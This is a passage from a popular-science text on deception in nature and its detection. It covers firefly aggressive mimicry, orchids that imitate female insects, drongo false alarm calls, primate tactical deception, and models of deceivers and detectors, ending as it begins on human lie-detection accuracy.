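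The method is common in one group of *Photuris*. By the time of Lloyd's *Occurrence of Aggressive Mimicry in Fireflies* (1984), observers had seen it in ten species, one of which preys on at least eleven other species. Females of some species change their reply to suit the male. By eating *Photinus* males, *Photuris* females also gain defensive steroids that they cannot make themselves, which protect them and their eggs from predators.

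### Nine captures in 92 observations

Few people have measured how often these females succeed, and therefore how dangerous they are. In *Deceptive Seduction by Femme Fatale Fireflies and Its Avoidance by Males*, Maquitico, Coronado and colleagues (2024) did so in a pine and oak forest in central Mexico, where *Photuris lugubris* hunts males of *Photinus palaciosi*, a species that flashes in synchrony. Two to four observers walked the forest paths each night between 30 June and 22 July 2023. When they found a hunting female, one of them watched her until she flew off or stopped answering males.

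They made 92 such observations of females, and nine (9.8%) ended in a capture. The risk to each male was probably lower, because a female often attracted several males in an evening. The observers did not mark the females, for fear of harming a small population, and probably watched some of them on more than one night.

The lure itself worked well. In 83 of the 92 observations, the female exchanged signals with at least one male. Females that exchanged signals more often also drew more males within five centimetres, the distance from which they usually attack (correlation 0.65). But females that drew more males this close were no more likely to catch one.

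The males' behaviour may explain why. A male *P. palaciosi* courting a female of his own species approaches her directly. But males often hovered less than a metre from a hunting *Photuris* for several minutes, exchanging flashes without coming closer. Those that landed often walked towards her slowly. When she moved towards a male, he generally dropped several centimetres, and she did not follow.

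Some females attacked as many as six times in a night, but all nine captures came on a female's first attack. Maquitico and colleagues suggest that some females may be better hunters. A successful female spends several hours eating, so good hunters would stop after one attack while poor ones kept trying. The females were not marked, so the researchers could not test this explanation.

Maquitico and colleagues cite earlier field observations by Lloyd in which *Photuris versicolor* caught 4%, 9%, 20% and 54% of the males of four prey species. Lloyd did not explain the differences. He also saw a female of another species answer 25 males before she caught one.

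### Why low capture rates do not prove evolved caution

Low capture rates are consistent with males having evolved to be wary of *Photuris*, but do not establish it, because many predators fail more often than they succeed even when their prey has evolved no specific defence against them. Hovering gives a male more flashes to judge, and dropping gets him out of reach, but dropping would help against almost any predator that lunges from a leaf.

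Hovering is more specific, because males seem to do it less with females of their own species, but that comparison rests on the field team's general impressions, not on timed approaches. Males might also have evolved to hover when a reply seems slightly wrong because it helps them avoid harmless females of other species. *The Role of Pigments in Light Color Variation of the Firefly* notes that more than ten firefly species may display at a single location in North America, and that distinctive flash patterns reduce mating mistakes.

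The capture rate may also be an underestimate. Observers could have missed females that caught a male early in the evening, because those females were less likely to be answering males when an observer came past. Feeding females do glow, however, and the team found four that were already eating. Females may also hunt in ways the team missed, such as catching males in flight.

Comparing populations could provide better evidence. *P. palaciosi* also lives in places where researchers have not found *Photuris*. If males from those places flew straight to a hunting female, while males from the Mexican study site hovered, the case for evolved caution would be much stronger. Even then, the difference might come from experience, since a male that survives one attack could learn to be careful.

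Fireflies may also have evolved ways to avoid *Photuris* females without having to tell their false replies from real ones. Many *Photinus* species court at twilight instead of in the dark, and predation by *Photuris* is one possible reason for the change. *The Role of Pigments in Light Color Variation of the Firefly* explains that courting at twilight has a drawback, because green flashes are harder for a mate to see against green leaves while there is still daylight.

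### Orchids that imitate female insects

Sexually deceptive orchids attract male insects mainly by giving off a scent like a female's sex pheromone, the chemical signal that leads males to her. A male lands on the flower, which offers no nectar, and may try to mate with it. In doing so he picks up packets of pollen, which he carries to the next flower that deceives him.

The copy can be very close. The Australian orchid *Chiloglottis trapeziformis* attracts its wasp by precisely imitating a single compound (Lehtonen and Whitehead, *Sexual deception*, 2014). In field experiments, males of this wasp could not tell the orchid's scent from a female's (Wong and Schiestl, *How an orchid harms its pollinator*, 2002).

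Male wasps learned to avoid areas that contained orchids, which was bad for any real female there. Males approached a female and tried to mate with her when there were no orchids nearby. Near orchids, she drew fewer approaches and no mating attempts, and a large patch of orchids reduced approaches more than a small one. Wong and Schiestl take this harm to females as a sign that wasps and orchids may be in an arms race.

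If so, much of the selection may fall on the females. A female that settled away from orchids would find mates more easily. One with a slightly different scent might stand out from the flowers, but only to males that already responded to that scent. A drongo can recognise her own eggs because she has seen them before, but a male wasp has usually never met the female he is looking for, so females cannot escape imitation by each having her own signature.

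All five Australian species of tongue orchid (*Cryptostylis*) rely on one wasp, *Lissopimpla excelsa*, for pollination. *Orchid sexual deceit provokes ejaculation* (Gaskett, Winnick and Herberstein, 2008) showed that the males frequently ejaculate on the flowers. *Orchid sexual deceit affects pollinator sperm transfer* (Brunton Martin, O'Hanlon and Gaskett, 2020) found that a male had about 50,000 sperm on average and released about a tenth of them in one encounter. Males that had mated with an orchid had significantly less sperm than males that had not, so visiting a few flowers in quick succession could leave a male short of sperm when he met a real female.

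Male wasps from places with tongue orchids released less sperm on the flowers than males from places without them. The wasps may have evolved this as a defence against the orchid. Brunton Martin and colleagues point out that the males may instead have learned to avoid orchids, or may release less sperm whenever females seem plentiful.

### What the wasps learn

Avoiding a place is a crude defence, and it does not seem to last. Whitehead and Peakall used synthetic pheromone to bait the wasp that pollinates *C. trapeziformis* (*Short-term but not long-term patch avoidance in an orchid-pollinating solitary wasp*, 2013). Visits fell sharply after the first minute and stayed low for the rest of the trial, even when it lasted an hour. But over periods of more than a day, a wasp was more likely to turn up at a spot where the researchers had caught it before, so if the males had learned to avoid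 the spot, they had apparently forgotten by the next day.

Weinstein, Davis and colleagues (2016), in *Behaviour of sexually deceived ichneumonid wasps and its implications for pollination*, found a similar pattern in the tongue orchid's wasp. They set out cut orchid flowers in a Perth park where the wasps were abundant but this orchid did not grow, and watched 240 males. Of those that landed on a first flower, 33.6% tried to mate with it. Only 59 males made a second visit and 18 a third, and the share trying to mate fell to 22.2% and then 11.1%. The last figure represents two wasps, but the decline was statistically significant.

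In a separate test, the researchers marked wasps that had touched the flower's pollen-bearing part. About a quarter came back and touched it again the same morning, and in a second calculation half did so within a week. These males can evidently become less interested in a flower for a few minutes, but many are soon deceived again.

Short-term avoidance may not be a defence against orchids. In many solitary wasps a female mates only once, so a male gains little by returning to a place where he has just mated. A male that treats the flower as a female he has mated with would leave the area for the same reason. The wasps in Perth grew less interested even though this orchid was absent from the site, which fits a general habit better than a response to local orchids. Lehtonen and Whitehead also leave open whether learned avoidance is an adaptation to deception or part of how males search for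 mates.

Besides scent and place, a male can use a flower's form as information. In *Sexually deceptive orchids with distinct flower morphologies elicit different behaviours*, de Jager, Reiter and colleagues (2025) found that a pollinator shared by orchids with different flower forms behaved differently on them. But by the time a male can judge a flower at close range, he has already spent time on it and may be about to pick up its pollen.

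### A model of the male's dilemma

To investigate why wasps have not evolved a better defence, Lehtonen and Whitehead modelled how a mimic and the males it deceives evolve together. They examined the effects of four factors: how much the mimic loses by producing the mimicry, how much a male loses by responding to a mimic, how common mimics are, and how well a mimic can do without deceiving any males.

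Each female's signal is a number. Real females follow a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1. Mimics follow a curve of the same width centred on x, so x = 0 is perfect mimicry. A male accepts any signal within a distance y of 0. If Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, he accepts a real female with probability

a = Φ(y) − Φ(−y)

and a mimic with probability

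b = Φ(y − x) − Φ(−y − x).

A choosier male has a smaller y, which lowers both a and b. Let p be the base rate, here the share of mimics among all the "females" he meets. A real mating uses one unit of his time and energy, a mating with a mimic uses r, and rejecting either uses s. His fitness is the number of real matings he gets per unit of time and energy:

w = (1 − p)a / [(1 − p)(a + s(1 − a)) + p(rb + s(1 − b))].

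The mimic's fitness is (β + b)g, where β is what it gains without deception, such as seeds from another form of pollination or prey caught by stalking. The factor g accounts for the drawbacks of producing the imitation. It equals 1 if there are none, and otherwise falls as the copy improves, reaching 1 − c for a perfect copy. At each step, x and y both shift in whichever direction raises fitness.

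The table shows the male's fitness when half the signals come from mimics, a mistaken mating uses 0.9 units and a rejection uses 0.1. Lehtonen and Whitehead use the same values in some of their calculations.

| Real females he rejects | Poor copy (x = 3) | Closer copy (x = 1) | Perfect copy (x = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32% | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| 13% | 0.84 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| 5% | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
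| None | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

When the mimic is a poor copy of a female, a male that rejects 13% of real females does far better than one that accepts everything. His choosiness creates strong selection for better mimicry, because he accepts only 7% of poor copies but 69% of closer ones. Once the copy has improved, choosiness raises his fitness by less than a tenth, and if the copy is perfect, choosiness only lowers it.

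The algebra shows why. If the copy is perfect, b equals a, and the male's fitness simplifies to

w = (1 − p) / [(1 − p) + pr + s(1 − a)/a].

Choosiness can change only the last term. If rejecting a signal takes any time, a male who rejects more signals makes that term larger and lowers his fitness. He rejects the same proportion of mimics as of real females, so the next signal he accepts is just as likely to come from a mimic, and he has wasted time on the signals he rejected.

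Selection can therefore first favour discrimination and later remove it, which Lehtonen and Whitehead describe as the males giving up. A wasp population that responds to every flower may have had choosier ancestors, so its behaviour now would not show that deception had always been harmless. Many bird hosts may accept cuckoo chicks for a related reason, since they would lose more by mistakenly rejecting their own young than by accepting a cuckoo.

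### When males win, and when neither side does

In Lehtonen and Whitehead's model, males usually stop trying to tell false females from real ones if mimicry takes few resources to produce, even when a mistaken mating is very harmful to them. Lehtonen and Whitehead think this helps explain why so many sexual deceptions use scent. Orchids already make waxy compounds for their outer surface, and a small chemical change may turn one of these into a false pheromone. A signal made of one or a few compounds also gives a male few details to check.

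If mimicry has moderate drawbacks, the outcome depends on how closely the mimic resembles the female at the start. If the resemblance is close enough, it keeps improving until males stop discriminating. Otherwise, each improvement brings too little benefit, and the mimicry disappears. When mimicry has large drawbacks and mistakes do males serious harm, the deception never becomes established.

Males can stay partly choosy, and mimics partly convincing, when good mimicry places a heavy burden on the mimic and it has few other ways to survive or reproduce. A mimic with a good alternative would abandon such a deception, but one that depends on it keeps a mediocre copy with flaws that males can detect. Lehtonen and Whitehead suggest a South African daisy, *Gorteria diffusa*, as an example of an ongoing arms race, though they do not know whether it has reached a stable state. Some of its flowers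 have raised black spots that male flies try to mate with. *Costs of deception and learned resistance in deceptive interactions* (2014) reports that the deception may harm the males by making it slower and harder for them to find real females. The flies vary widely in how they respond, and seem to learn to tell the spots from females.

In Lehtonen and Whitehead's model, males become less choosy on the way to the final outcome when mimics are rare, but the outcome itself stays the same. This differs from the cost-benefit condition for detection, in which a detector's upkeep can outweigh its benefit when the deceiver is rare. The model includes no upkeep, so males lose only by making mistakes and by spending time on rejections.

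The model also sets r no higher than 1, so a mistaken mating never takes more from a male than a real one. This assumption suits orchids better than predatory fireflies. For a male firefly that is eaten, r should include all the matings he would have had if he had lived. If r is ten and the other values stay the same, he should reject about 60% of real females when faced with the closer copy in the table, compared with about a quarter when r is 0.9. But the simplified formula for a perfect copy holds for any r, so he would gain nothing by being choosy even if the mimic were deadly. Unlike a bird, which can avoid every banded insect and eat something else, a male that avoids every female has no offspring.

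The real females in Lehtonen and Whitehead's model never change their signals, although Lehtonen and Whitehead acknowledge that new signals might offer an escape from the deception. Lloyd thought that predation by *Photuris* had been crucial to the divergence of flash signals among American fireflies. If he was right, the model leaves out an important part of the arms race.

### Does greater danger go with better detection?

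The two cases seem at first to support the life-dinner principle. A male firefly can lose his life, and he hovers, lands carefully and usually escapes, whereas a male wasp loses some time and perhaps a tenth of his sperm, and often returns to the orchids. Maquitico and colleagues use the principle to explain why hunting *Photuris* females so often fail.

But a low capture rate and a high rate of mating with flowers measure different things. An orchid succeeds if a male touches the right part of it, while a *Photuris* female must also seize an insect that can fly away. Her signals brought plenty of males within five centimetres, and many of them may have been as deceived as the wasps but quick enough to escape. Comparing detection alone would require knowing how much less often males of each species approach a false female than a real one.

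Differences within each group also fit the principle poorly. Males of all four prey species that Lloyd watched risked death, yet *P. versicolor* caught 4% of the males of one species and 54% of the males of another. Among orchids, Gaskett and colleagues found that the species that provoke ejaculation have the highest pollination success, so the males that lose most are deceived most often. This may be because a flower convincing enough to provoke ejaculation is also convincing enough to get pollinated.

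Gaskett and colleagues help to explain why such losses do not cause the wasp population to collapse. An unfertilised wasp egg develops into a son, and a fertilised one usually into a daughter. A female that never mates because the local males are busy with orchids can therefore still produce sons, which may then pollinate more orchids. Selection still acts on individual males, because a male that wastes his sperm fathers fewer daughters than one that saves it.

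Apart from the difference in what they stand to lose, the male firefly has more chances than the male wasp to detect a deception. Each flash he gives brings another reply, so by hovering for a few minutes he can compare many replies while staying out of reach. The wasp follows a scent that may consist of a single compound, and smelling more of it gives him no new information. A *Photuris* female that hunts several species also has to copy several codes, and she is much larger than the females she imitates. Maquitico and colleagues often saw females press their lanterns against a leaf, which may hide this size difference.

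But while a male firefly hovers at a distance, exchanging flashes with a real female, a less cautious rival may reach her first. A few minutes' delay is more likely to make him lose her when there are more males around each female. The best amount of caution therefore depends on his competitors as well as on the predator, and a population of hasty males could be well adapted even where predators eat some of them.

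Bolas spiders would allow a cleaner test of the life-dinner principle. Like orchids, they lure males by imitating a female's scent, in this case a moth's pheromone, but they kill the males they catch. If danger drives detection, male moths should be better than orchid-pollinating wasps at telling a false scent from a real one. If a simple scent can be copied so easily and accurately that males cannot detect the fake, the moths should do no better than the wasps, even though they have far more to lose.

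## False alarm calls and the cleverness of deceivers and detectors

The fork-tailed drongo, the African bird whose eggs the African cuckoo copies, steals food by giving false alarm calls. Its victims respond less after hearing the same call a few times, and the drongo then changes the call. An orchid, by contrast, can do nothing to win back a male wasp, who may lose interest in orchids for a few minutes after one has deceived him. Drongos and their victims can both adjust within an hour, whereas prinias and cuckoo finches took decades to change their eggs. Some biologists think that contests like this, repeated over evolutionary time, explain why some animals became so intelligent.

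### Theft by false alarm

In the Kalahari Desert, drongos spend over a quarter of their time following other animals that forage on the ground, such as pied babblers and meerkats. When a drongo sees a predator and gives the alarm, these animals run for cover. They can spend less time watching for predators while a drongo is near, so they find more food. But when one of them has found something good to eat, the drongo may give the alarm with no predator in sight and take what the fleeing animal drops.

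Tom Flower followed 50 individually ringed drongos for eleven months in a study published in 2011. According to National Geographic's *The bird that cries hawk*, about half of their thefts involved a false alarm, and they gave roughly three false alarms for every true one. Flower found no difference in structure between true and false alarms. When he played recordings to babblers and meerkats, they were as likely to abandon their food after a false alarm as after a true one, but did not abandon it after other drongo calls. Young drongos follow adults on these raids and later give false alarms themselves, so they probably learn to do this by watching.

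In *Deception by Flexible Alarm Mimicry in an African Bird*, Flower, Gribble and Ridley (2014) extended the work to 64 drongos and recorded 688 attempted thefts in 847.5 hours of observation. Stolen food made up 23% of what the drongos ate by weight. If false alarms account for about half of the stolen food, they supply roughly a tenth of a drongo's diet. Drongos can also take food by force. The University of Cape Town reports that they robbed more than 25 bird species and relied on false alarms most when stealing small items from animals larger than themselves, which are harder to rob by force.

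### Why victims keep listening

A babbler that flees from a false alarm loses a meal, while one that ignores a true alarm may be killed. In the detection formula, its C (the lost meal) is therefore small and its H (the risk of death) is very large. Cuckoo hosts face the opposite risks, because they lose more by accepting a cuckoo's egg than by mistakenly rejecting one of their own.

If true and false calls sound the same, the babbler should ignore both only if the share of false alarms exceeds H/(C + H), as with any flawless copy. When three in four alarms are false, it should ignore them only if a true warning is worth less than three meals. Suppose, using invented numbers, that ignoring a true alarm leads to death one time in a hundred, and that the rest of a babbler's life is worth 5,000 meals of the kind the drongo steals. Ignoring a true alarm then loses the babbler 50 meals on average,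 so it should keep fleeing until about 98% of alarms are false. The proportion of false alarms is probably above three in four when the babbler is holding food, because that is when the drongo can gain from them, but it would have to be far higher for ignoring every alarm to be worthwhile.

Honest callers also make mistakes, which makes the drongo's deception somewhat harder to detect. Turner, Spike and Magrath (2023), in *The evolution of eavesdropping on heterospecific alarm calls*, modelled when selection favours fleeing at another species' alarms. Calls are most useful to a listener when the caller is about as vulnerable as the listener to the same predators. Such a caller gives many needless alarms, because overlooking a predator would harm it more than fleeing for nothing. The most useful calls can therefore be wrong more often than less useful ones. A babbler that flees and sees no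 hawk can't easily tell whether the drongo deceived it or made a mistake.

In the same model, selection can also favour staying put where predators are extremely common, because an animal that fled at every alarm would not get enough to eat. Very frequent false alarms could presumably have a similar effect.

### Changing the call

Babblers have a partial defence because they habituate, meaning that they respond less to a call when they hear it repeatedly. Habituation can detect a false call even when it has no audible flaw, because it depends on what has recently followed that type of call rather than on how the call sounds.

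Flower and colleagues tested this on 22 babblers in 11 groups. They gave a babbler some food, played it three alarm calls 20 minutes apart, and timed how long it took to resume feeding after each. In some trials all three calls were the same, either a drongo's own alarm or a drongo's imitation of a glossy starling's alarm. In others the third call was of the other type. The babblers resumed feeding sooner after the third call than after the first if all three were the same, but took as long as they had after the first if the third was different. The order of the two types made no difference.

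A shorter response is a sensible compromise between full flight and ignoring the call, the only two options in the simple calculation. A babbler that only looks up, or runs a little way and comes straight back, still has some protection from a real hawk and is less likely to lose its food.

Each drongo in the study used between 9 and 32 types of alarm, with an average of 17. Across the population, the researchers counted 51 types in false alarms, 45 of them imitations of other species. Drongos used only imitations in 42% of false alarms and combined them with their own calls in another 27%. In a separate playback experiment with 20 babblers, imitated alarms delayed feeding for longer than the drongo's own alarm did, but an imitation of a babbler worked no better than an imitation of a starling. Drongos nevertheless tended to imitate a species' own alarm when stealing from it. Flower and colleagues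 suggest that this may be a reliable rule of thumb when drongos rob many species and the value of each call keeps changing.

Wild drongos also change their calls in the way that would best overcome habituation in their targets. In 151 repeat attempts to rob the same target, the drongo switched to a different type of alarm 74% of the time. Switching was more common after a failure, and drongos that switched after a failure were more successful than those that repeated the same type. These last two results only just reach statistical significance, and drongos that switch might differ in other ways from those that don't. But the playbacks, in which the researchers chose the calls, also support the conclusion that switching helps.

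A drongo partly escapes frequency-dependent selection because, unlike a hoverfly, which cannot change its stripes, it can switch to another call when one becomes too common. Flower and colleagues compare this to malaria parasites, which evade the immune system by varying their surface proteins. Imitation also makes habituation more dangerous for the victim, because a babbler that stops responding to starling alarms after hearing drongos imitate them will also miss warnings from real starlings.

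Changing calls may work only temporarily, since victims could eventually habituate to every call a drongo knows. They could also identify the caller and distrust every alarm from a drongo that has deceived them. Flower and colleagues expect these defences to favour drongos that learn more calls and hide their identity.

To do this, a drongo only needs to learn that a call which has just failed is likely to fail again. It doesn't need to know what a babbler believes. Flower told Morell (2014), in *African Bird Shouts False Alarms to Deceive and Steal, Study Shows*, that he doubts drongos have theory of mind, the ability to represent what another individual believes or intends. Associative learning, in which an animal connects an action with its result, could be enough. *Spontaneous Innovation for Future Deception in a Male Chimpanzee* makes the same point about primates, which may deceive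 simply because they have learned how others respond.

### Checking the caller

Siberian jays pay attention to who is calling. They live in territorial groups and give warning calls when they see a perched predator. Neighbours that intrude on a territory sometimes give the same call when there is no predator, to get at food. In *Who do you trust?*, Cunha and Griesser (2021) played warning calls to breeding jays in the wild. The breeders fled sooner and stayed away longer when the caller was a former member of their group than when it was a neighbour or a stranger. If jays judge a call by who makes it, a deceptive neighbour gains nothing by changing its call.

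A second channel, such as sight, can also expose a false signal. Pairs of Australian magpie-larks defend their territory with duets, in which the male and female sing alternate notes and display with their wings. A rival that hears a duet has reason to expect two defenders, but one bird can sing both parts. Ręk and Magrath (2017), in *Deceptive vocal duets and multimodal display in a songbird*, found that magpie-larks did this almost only during nesting, when their partner was elsewhere. The lone singer usually sang one part after the other instead of alternating them, and it hid and did not display.

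Recordings of these false duets provoked territory owners as much as recordings of real ones. Ręk and Magrath then added robots made from a male and a female magpie-lark found dead. The Scientist reports that males sang about half as many songs in reply when they saw one robot move as when they saw two. The birds could tell how many rivals there were by sight, but not by sound alone. A lone magpie-lark can imitate its partner's song much more easily than it can fake the sight of two birds moving.

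Katherine Gentry, a behavioural ecologist who was not involved, objected that playing the recordings from a single speaker may have made even the real duets less convincing. Magrath answered that the robots stood only half a metre apart, too close for the birds to tell one speaker from two, and that the number of speakers stayed the same when the number of robots changed. The single speaker therefore doesn't bias the comparison between one robot and two, but the claim that false duets sound as threatening as real ones would be stronger if tested with two speakers placed further apart.

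By hiding, the lone singer keeps its rivals from using sight, the more informative channel. If they ignored every duet from birds they could not see, a real pair hidden by leaves could surprise them. Sight therefore helps rivals detect the deception only where the singers are in view, or where honest pairs show themselves so regularly that hiding becomes suspicious.

What a receiver sees can also mislead it. In a later experiment, described in Australian National University's *Reality and illusion in magpie-lark song-and-dance duets* (2022), a duet was less threatening when its two speakers were placed apart. When the researchers put the two robots together but left the speakers apart, the birds responded more strongly, as if the singers were side by side. The sound alone also carries more information than the false duets might suggest. Ręk and Magrath (2023), in *The quality of avian vocal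 duets can be assessed independently*, played duets with different timing to 144 pairs. Individuals began an average of 2.2 songs in reply to a perfectly regular duet, 0.9 when one singer's notes arrived late, as they do if it is further away, and 0.2 when the notes were irregular and overlapped. Magpie-larks therefore listen closely to timing, but they did not treat two parts sung in sequence as a sign of a lone singer.

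### Deception and the size of primate brains

According to the Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis, which goes back to work by Nicholas Humphrey in the 1970s, primates evolved their intelligence largely to deal with one another. Finding fruit takes a limited amount of intelligence, but a monkey must be more intelligent than its rivals to outwit them, and may need to become more intelligent still if they do. Deception and its detection could therefore have driven brains to grow, even though brain tissue uses a lot of energy.

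Monkeys and apes have brains about twice as large as expected for mammals of their size, mainly because of an enlarged neocortex, the folded outer part of the brain. In *Neocortex size predicts deception rate in primates*, Byrne and Corp (2004) tested whether primates with a larger neocortex deceive more. As a measure of social skill that would work for many species, they used reports of tactical deception that expert observers had made over years of fieldwork. In tactical deception, an animal uses an ordinary act where another individual is likely to misread it, to the deceiver's advantage. National Geographic's *Machiavellian Monkeys* reports that across 18 species from all the main branches of primates, those with a larger neocortex deceived more.

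The correlation does not show that deception made brains larger, because brains may have grown for some other reason and then made deception easier to learn. Byrne and Corp suggest that the size of the neocortex may limit what primates can learn in social settings, which fits this reading at least as well. Researchers have also compared other abilities across primates, including tool use, innovation and social learning, and Lefebvre (2012) describes attempts to combine such measures into a single scale of general intelligence. If clever species do more of everything, a link between brain size and deception is weak evidence of a special role for deception.

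Experiments and systematic recordings are rarer than field reports. *Can monkeys mislead* (Akst 2009) describes an experiment in which low-ranking capuchin monkeys gave false predator alarms that made higher-ranking animals leave food. For *Do golden snub-nosed monkeys use deceptive alarm calls during competition for food?*, Wang, Kong and colleagues (2023) filmed a free-ranging band in China with ten cameras to identify each caller. The monkeys gave deceptive alarms, and adult females gave the most. But the researchers found no direct evidence of a counter-strategy, and the monkeys responded to alarms more often, not less, when competition for food was high. An arms race in intelligence requires both sides to respond, but this study provides clear evidence of a response only from the deceivers.

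Drongos raise another difficulty for the hypothesis. They vary their deception according to their victims' responses, and their victims adjust in turn, but simple learning could explain both. Small-brained mammals may also deceive flexibly. *Catch me if you can*, a study of wild black-striped mice, describes highly flexible dodging that may amount to intentional deception. If so, an animal need not have a large brain to deceive or to resist deception, although having one might still make it better at both.

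### How cooperation could favour hidden cheating

*Cooperation creates selection for tactical deception* (McNally and Jackson, 2013) proposed a more specific link between social life and deception. Many animals help only those that help them. A partner that openly refuses to help soon stops receiving help, but one that hides its refusal can keep receiving it. The more a species relies on conditional cooperation, the more its members can gain from hidden cheating.

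In their model, individuals meet in pairs. Helping gives the partner a benefit b and costs the helper c. Conditional cooperators try to help only other cooperators. Open cheats never help, but cooperators mistakenly help them in a share s of encounters. Deceivers never help either, but spend d on hiding it, and a cooperator fails to recognise a deceiver with probability q. A deceiver therefore receives help from cooperators in a share q + s − qs of encounters. In a population made up almost entirely of cooperators, a cooperator gains b − c per round, an open cheat gains bs, and a deceiver gains

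b(q + s − qs) − d.

McNally and Jackson use a benefit of b = 1.5 for receiving help, a loss of c = 0.5 for giving it, and a probability of s = 0.2 that an open cheat receives help. Cooperators then gain 1.0 and open cheats 0.3. If deception reduces a deceiver's gain by 0.1 and succeeds 80% of the time, deceivers gain 1.16 and spread. If it succeeds only half the time, they gain 0.8 and die out. Cooperators that are good at detecting open cheats may therefore still be vulnerable to hidden ones.

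If q stays constant, successful deceivers replace the cooperators they depend on. Nobody then helps anybody, but deceivers still put effort d into hiding, so open cheats, which save that effort, replace them. Deception can last only if it works less well as it becomes more common. McNally and Jackson suppose that cooperators learn to spot deceivers as they meet more of them, much as babblers habituate to a repeated alarm. In the simplest version, q equals the share of the population that does not deceive. With the same values of b, c and s, this version gives a stable mixture of cooperators and deceivers.

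| Effort spent on each deception (d) | Share of deceivers | Average gain per round |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50% | 0.35 |
| 0.2 | 32% | 0.56 |
| 0.3 | 19% | 0.73 |
| 0.4 | 9% | 0.87 |

Deceivers and cooperators do equally well at each of these points, but worse than the 1.0 that everyone would gain if all cooperated. Deception that takes little effort therefore harms everyone in the long run, including the deceivers. But the model does not represent intelligence directly. Its deceivers are all of one kind and never become more skilful. Its cooperators detect deception better when it is common, but this ability does not reduce their payoff. The model explains why deception should accompany cooperation, and only suggests that selection might then favour cleverer deceivers.

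McNally and Jackson tested the prediction on 24 primate species. They scored each species from 0 to 3 by how many of three cooperative behaviours it shows: forming coalitions, sharing food and caring for another's young. They took most of their deception records from the collection Byrne and Corp had used, and added later reports. Their analysis allowed for how closely the species are related, the size of the neocortex relative to the rest of the brain, and the number of papers on each species, since observers see more deception in species they watch for longer.

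More cooperative species deceived more, both among free-ranging animals (p = 0.010) and when McNally and Jackson included captive ones (p = 0.005). Once the analysis included cooperation, neocortex size no longer had a significant effect. This weakens the case for brain size as the main influence on deception, but does not rule out a role for it. In the free-ranging data, the estimated effect of neocortex size was 0.83, with a standard error of 0.63, so the true effect could be anything from slightly negative to large. An analysis of only 24 species has little power to separate two influences that may be correlated.

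McNally and Jackson call their comparison initial support, not an authoritative test. Nearly all the records are anecdotes, and observers who expect cooperative species to be cunning may notice more deception in them. Their score also does not distinguish a species that shares food every day from one that does so occasionally. They tested what predicts deception, so their results cannot show whether deception made brains larger. The model also predicts that deception should be more frequent where each act of cooperation takes more from the helper, which would be harder to explain away. Better observations could test this within a single species.

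### When a race in cleverness stops

Even if deception selects for intelligence, the arms race need not continue. *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences* (Heller and Mohlin, 2019) models a population in which each individual has a set of preferences and a level of cognitive ability, with higher levels using more resources. When two individuals of different levels meet, the cleverer one may deceive the other and make it believe anything about what the deceiver will do. If no deception occurs, each sees the other's preferences, so a would-be cheat is easy to recognise.

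Suppose that everyone has the lowest level and cooperates, and that an individual who cheated a cooperator would gain g more than by cooperating. A cleverer mutant pays k for its extra ability in every encounter, but manages to deceive its partner only in a share q of them. In the rest it can cooperate like everyone else. It does better than its neighbours only if qg exceeds k, that is, if

g > k/q.

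Heller and Mohlin define the effective cost of deception as the smallest value of k/q among the higher levels. Suppose, as an invented example, that cheating brings a gain of 0.5 and that k is 0.3 for the mutant with the lowest k/q. The mutant fails if it deceives half its partners, because the effective cost is then 0.6, which exceeds the gain, but it spreads if it deceives three quarters of them, because the effective cost falls to 0.4.

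Heller and Mohlin prove that, in most games, a population can be stable only if everyone plays in the way that maximises their joint gain. Everyone in a stable population also has the lowest level of cognitive ability, because a cleverer individual would gain nothing from the extra brain tissue. They conclude that an arms race in intelligence can happen only while a population is away from equilibrium, or in special kinds of game. One such game is rock-paper-scissors, where one player's gain is always the other's loss. There the population can settle at a stable mixture of cognitive levels, in which cleverer players win more often but the upkeep of their brains cancels out this advantage.

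In McNally and Jackson's model, by contrast, deceivers can persist indefinitely alongside cooperators. The main reason for the difference is that their deceivers become easier to recognise as they become common, while in Heller and Mohlin's model the chance of deception depends only on the two individuals' levels. Heller and Mohlin also assume that individuals are always as good at detecting deception as they are at deceiving, though they acknowledge that the two abilities probably differ. A species whose members were much better at detecting than at deceiving might behave quite differently.

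The model makes large brains harder to explain by deception alone. They would have to come from an arms race that is still going on, from conflicts in which one side's gain is the other's loss, or from abilities that are also useful for something else. However, the model does not predict how long a population can stay away from equilibrium, and an arms race that lasted a few million years could still have enlarged the brains of many species.

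### Other explanations of large brains

Cauchoix and Chaine (2016), in *How Can We Study the Evolution of Animal Minds?*, review three groups of explanations for the evolution of intelligence. In ecological explanations, intelligence evolved because it helps animals find and extract food, cope with supplies that vary by place and season, or defend large territories. Social explanations include competing for rank in large groups, but also managing lasting friendships and partnerships, which need not involve deceit. The third explanation is that intelligence buffers animals against change by helping them respond well to unfamiliar conditions.

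Comparisons between species give some support to both accounts. Brain size varies with diet in mammals, which supports the ecological account, and both brain size and neocortex size vary with the size of social groups, which supports the social one. These influences are hard to separate because a species' diet can affect the size of its groups, and larger groups give animals more individuals to cooperate with and deceive. Cauchoix and Chaine note that such comparisons cannot establish cause and rely on present conditions as a guide to past ones. For example, a monkey species that now lives in large groups may have evolved its brain size when its groups were small.

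Experiments on living populations can test causes more directly. Cauchoix and Chaine describe an experiment in which two generations of breeding guppies for large or small brains produced a 9% difference in relative brain size. Large-brained females also did better in a test of learning about numbers. This suggests that brain size can respond quickly to selection, but the researchers imposed that selection. Testing the role of deception would require keeping populations with and without deceivers, on the same diet and in groups of the same size, and seeing whether the animals exposed to deceivers evolved better learning or larger brains than those that were not.

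## Human liars and human lie detection

In experiments, people who judge whether a stranger is lying do only slightly better than chance. If selection favours victims that detect deception, people should be good at it. They can question a suspected liar, remember who has lied before, and work out what a speaker wants them to believe. They also have plenty to lose from lies about money, sex or an approaching enemy.

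### How well people tell lies from truths

In a typical experiment, some people lie and others tell the truth, often on video, and participants judge which is which. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 206 documents and 24,483 judges, who decided in real time without training or equipment. On average, the judges were right 54% of the time. They recognised 61% of truths but only 47% of lies, because they tended to believe what they heard.

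In the detection formula, these judges catch a share h = 47% of deceptions and wrongly reject a share f = 39% of honest statements. Psychologists often combine the two figures into one measure of discrimination,

d′ = z(h) − z(f),

where z(x) is the point on a standard bell curve below which a share x of the curve lies. A judge who cannot tell lies from truths scores zero. The average lie judge scores about 0.2, while the imaginary detector in the opening example, which catches 80% of deceptions and rejects 5% of honest signals, scores about 2.5.

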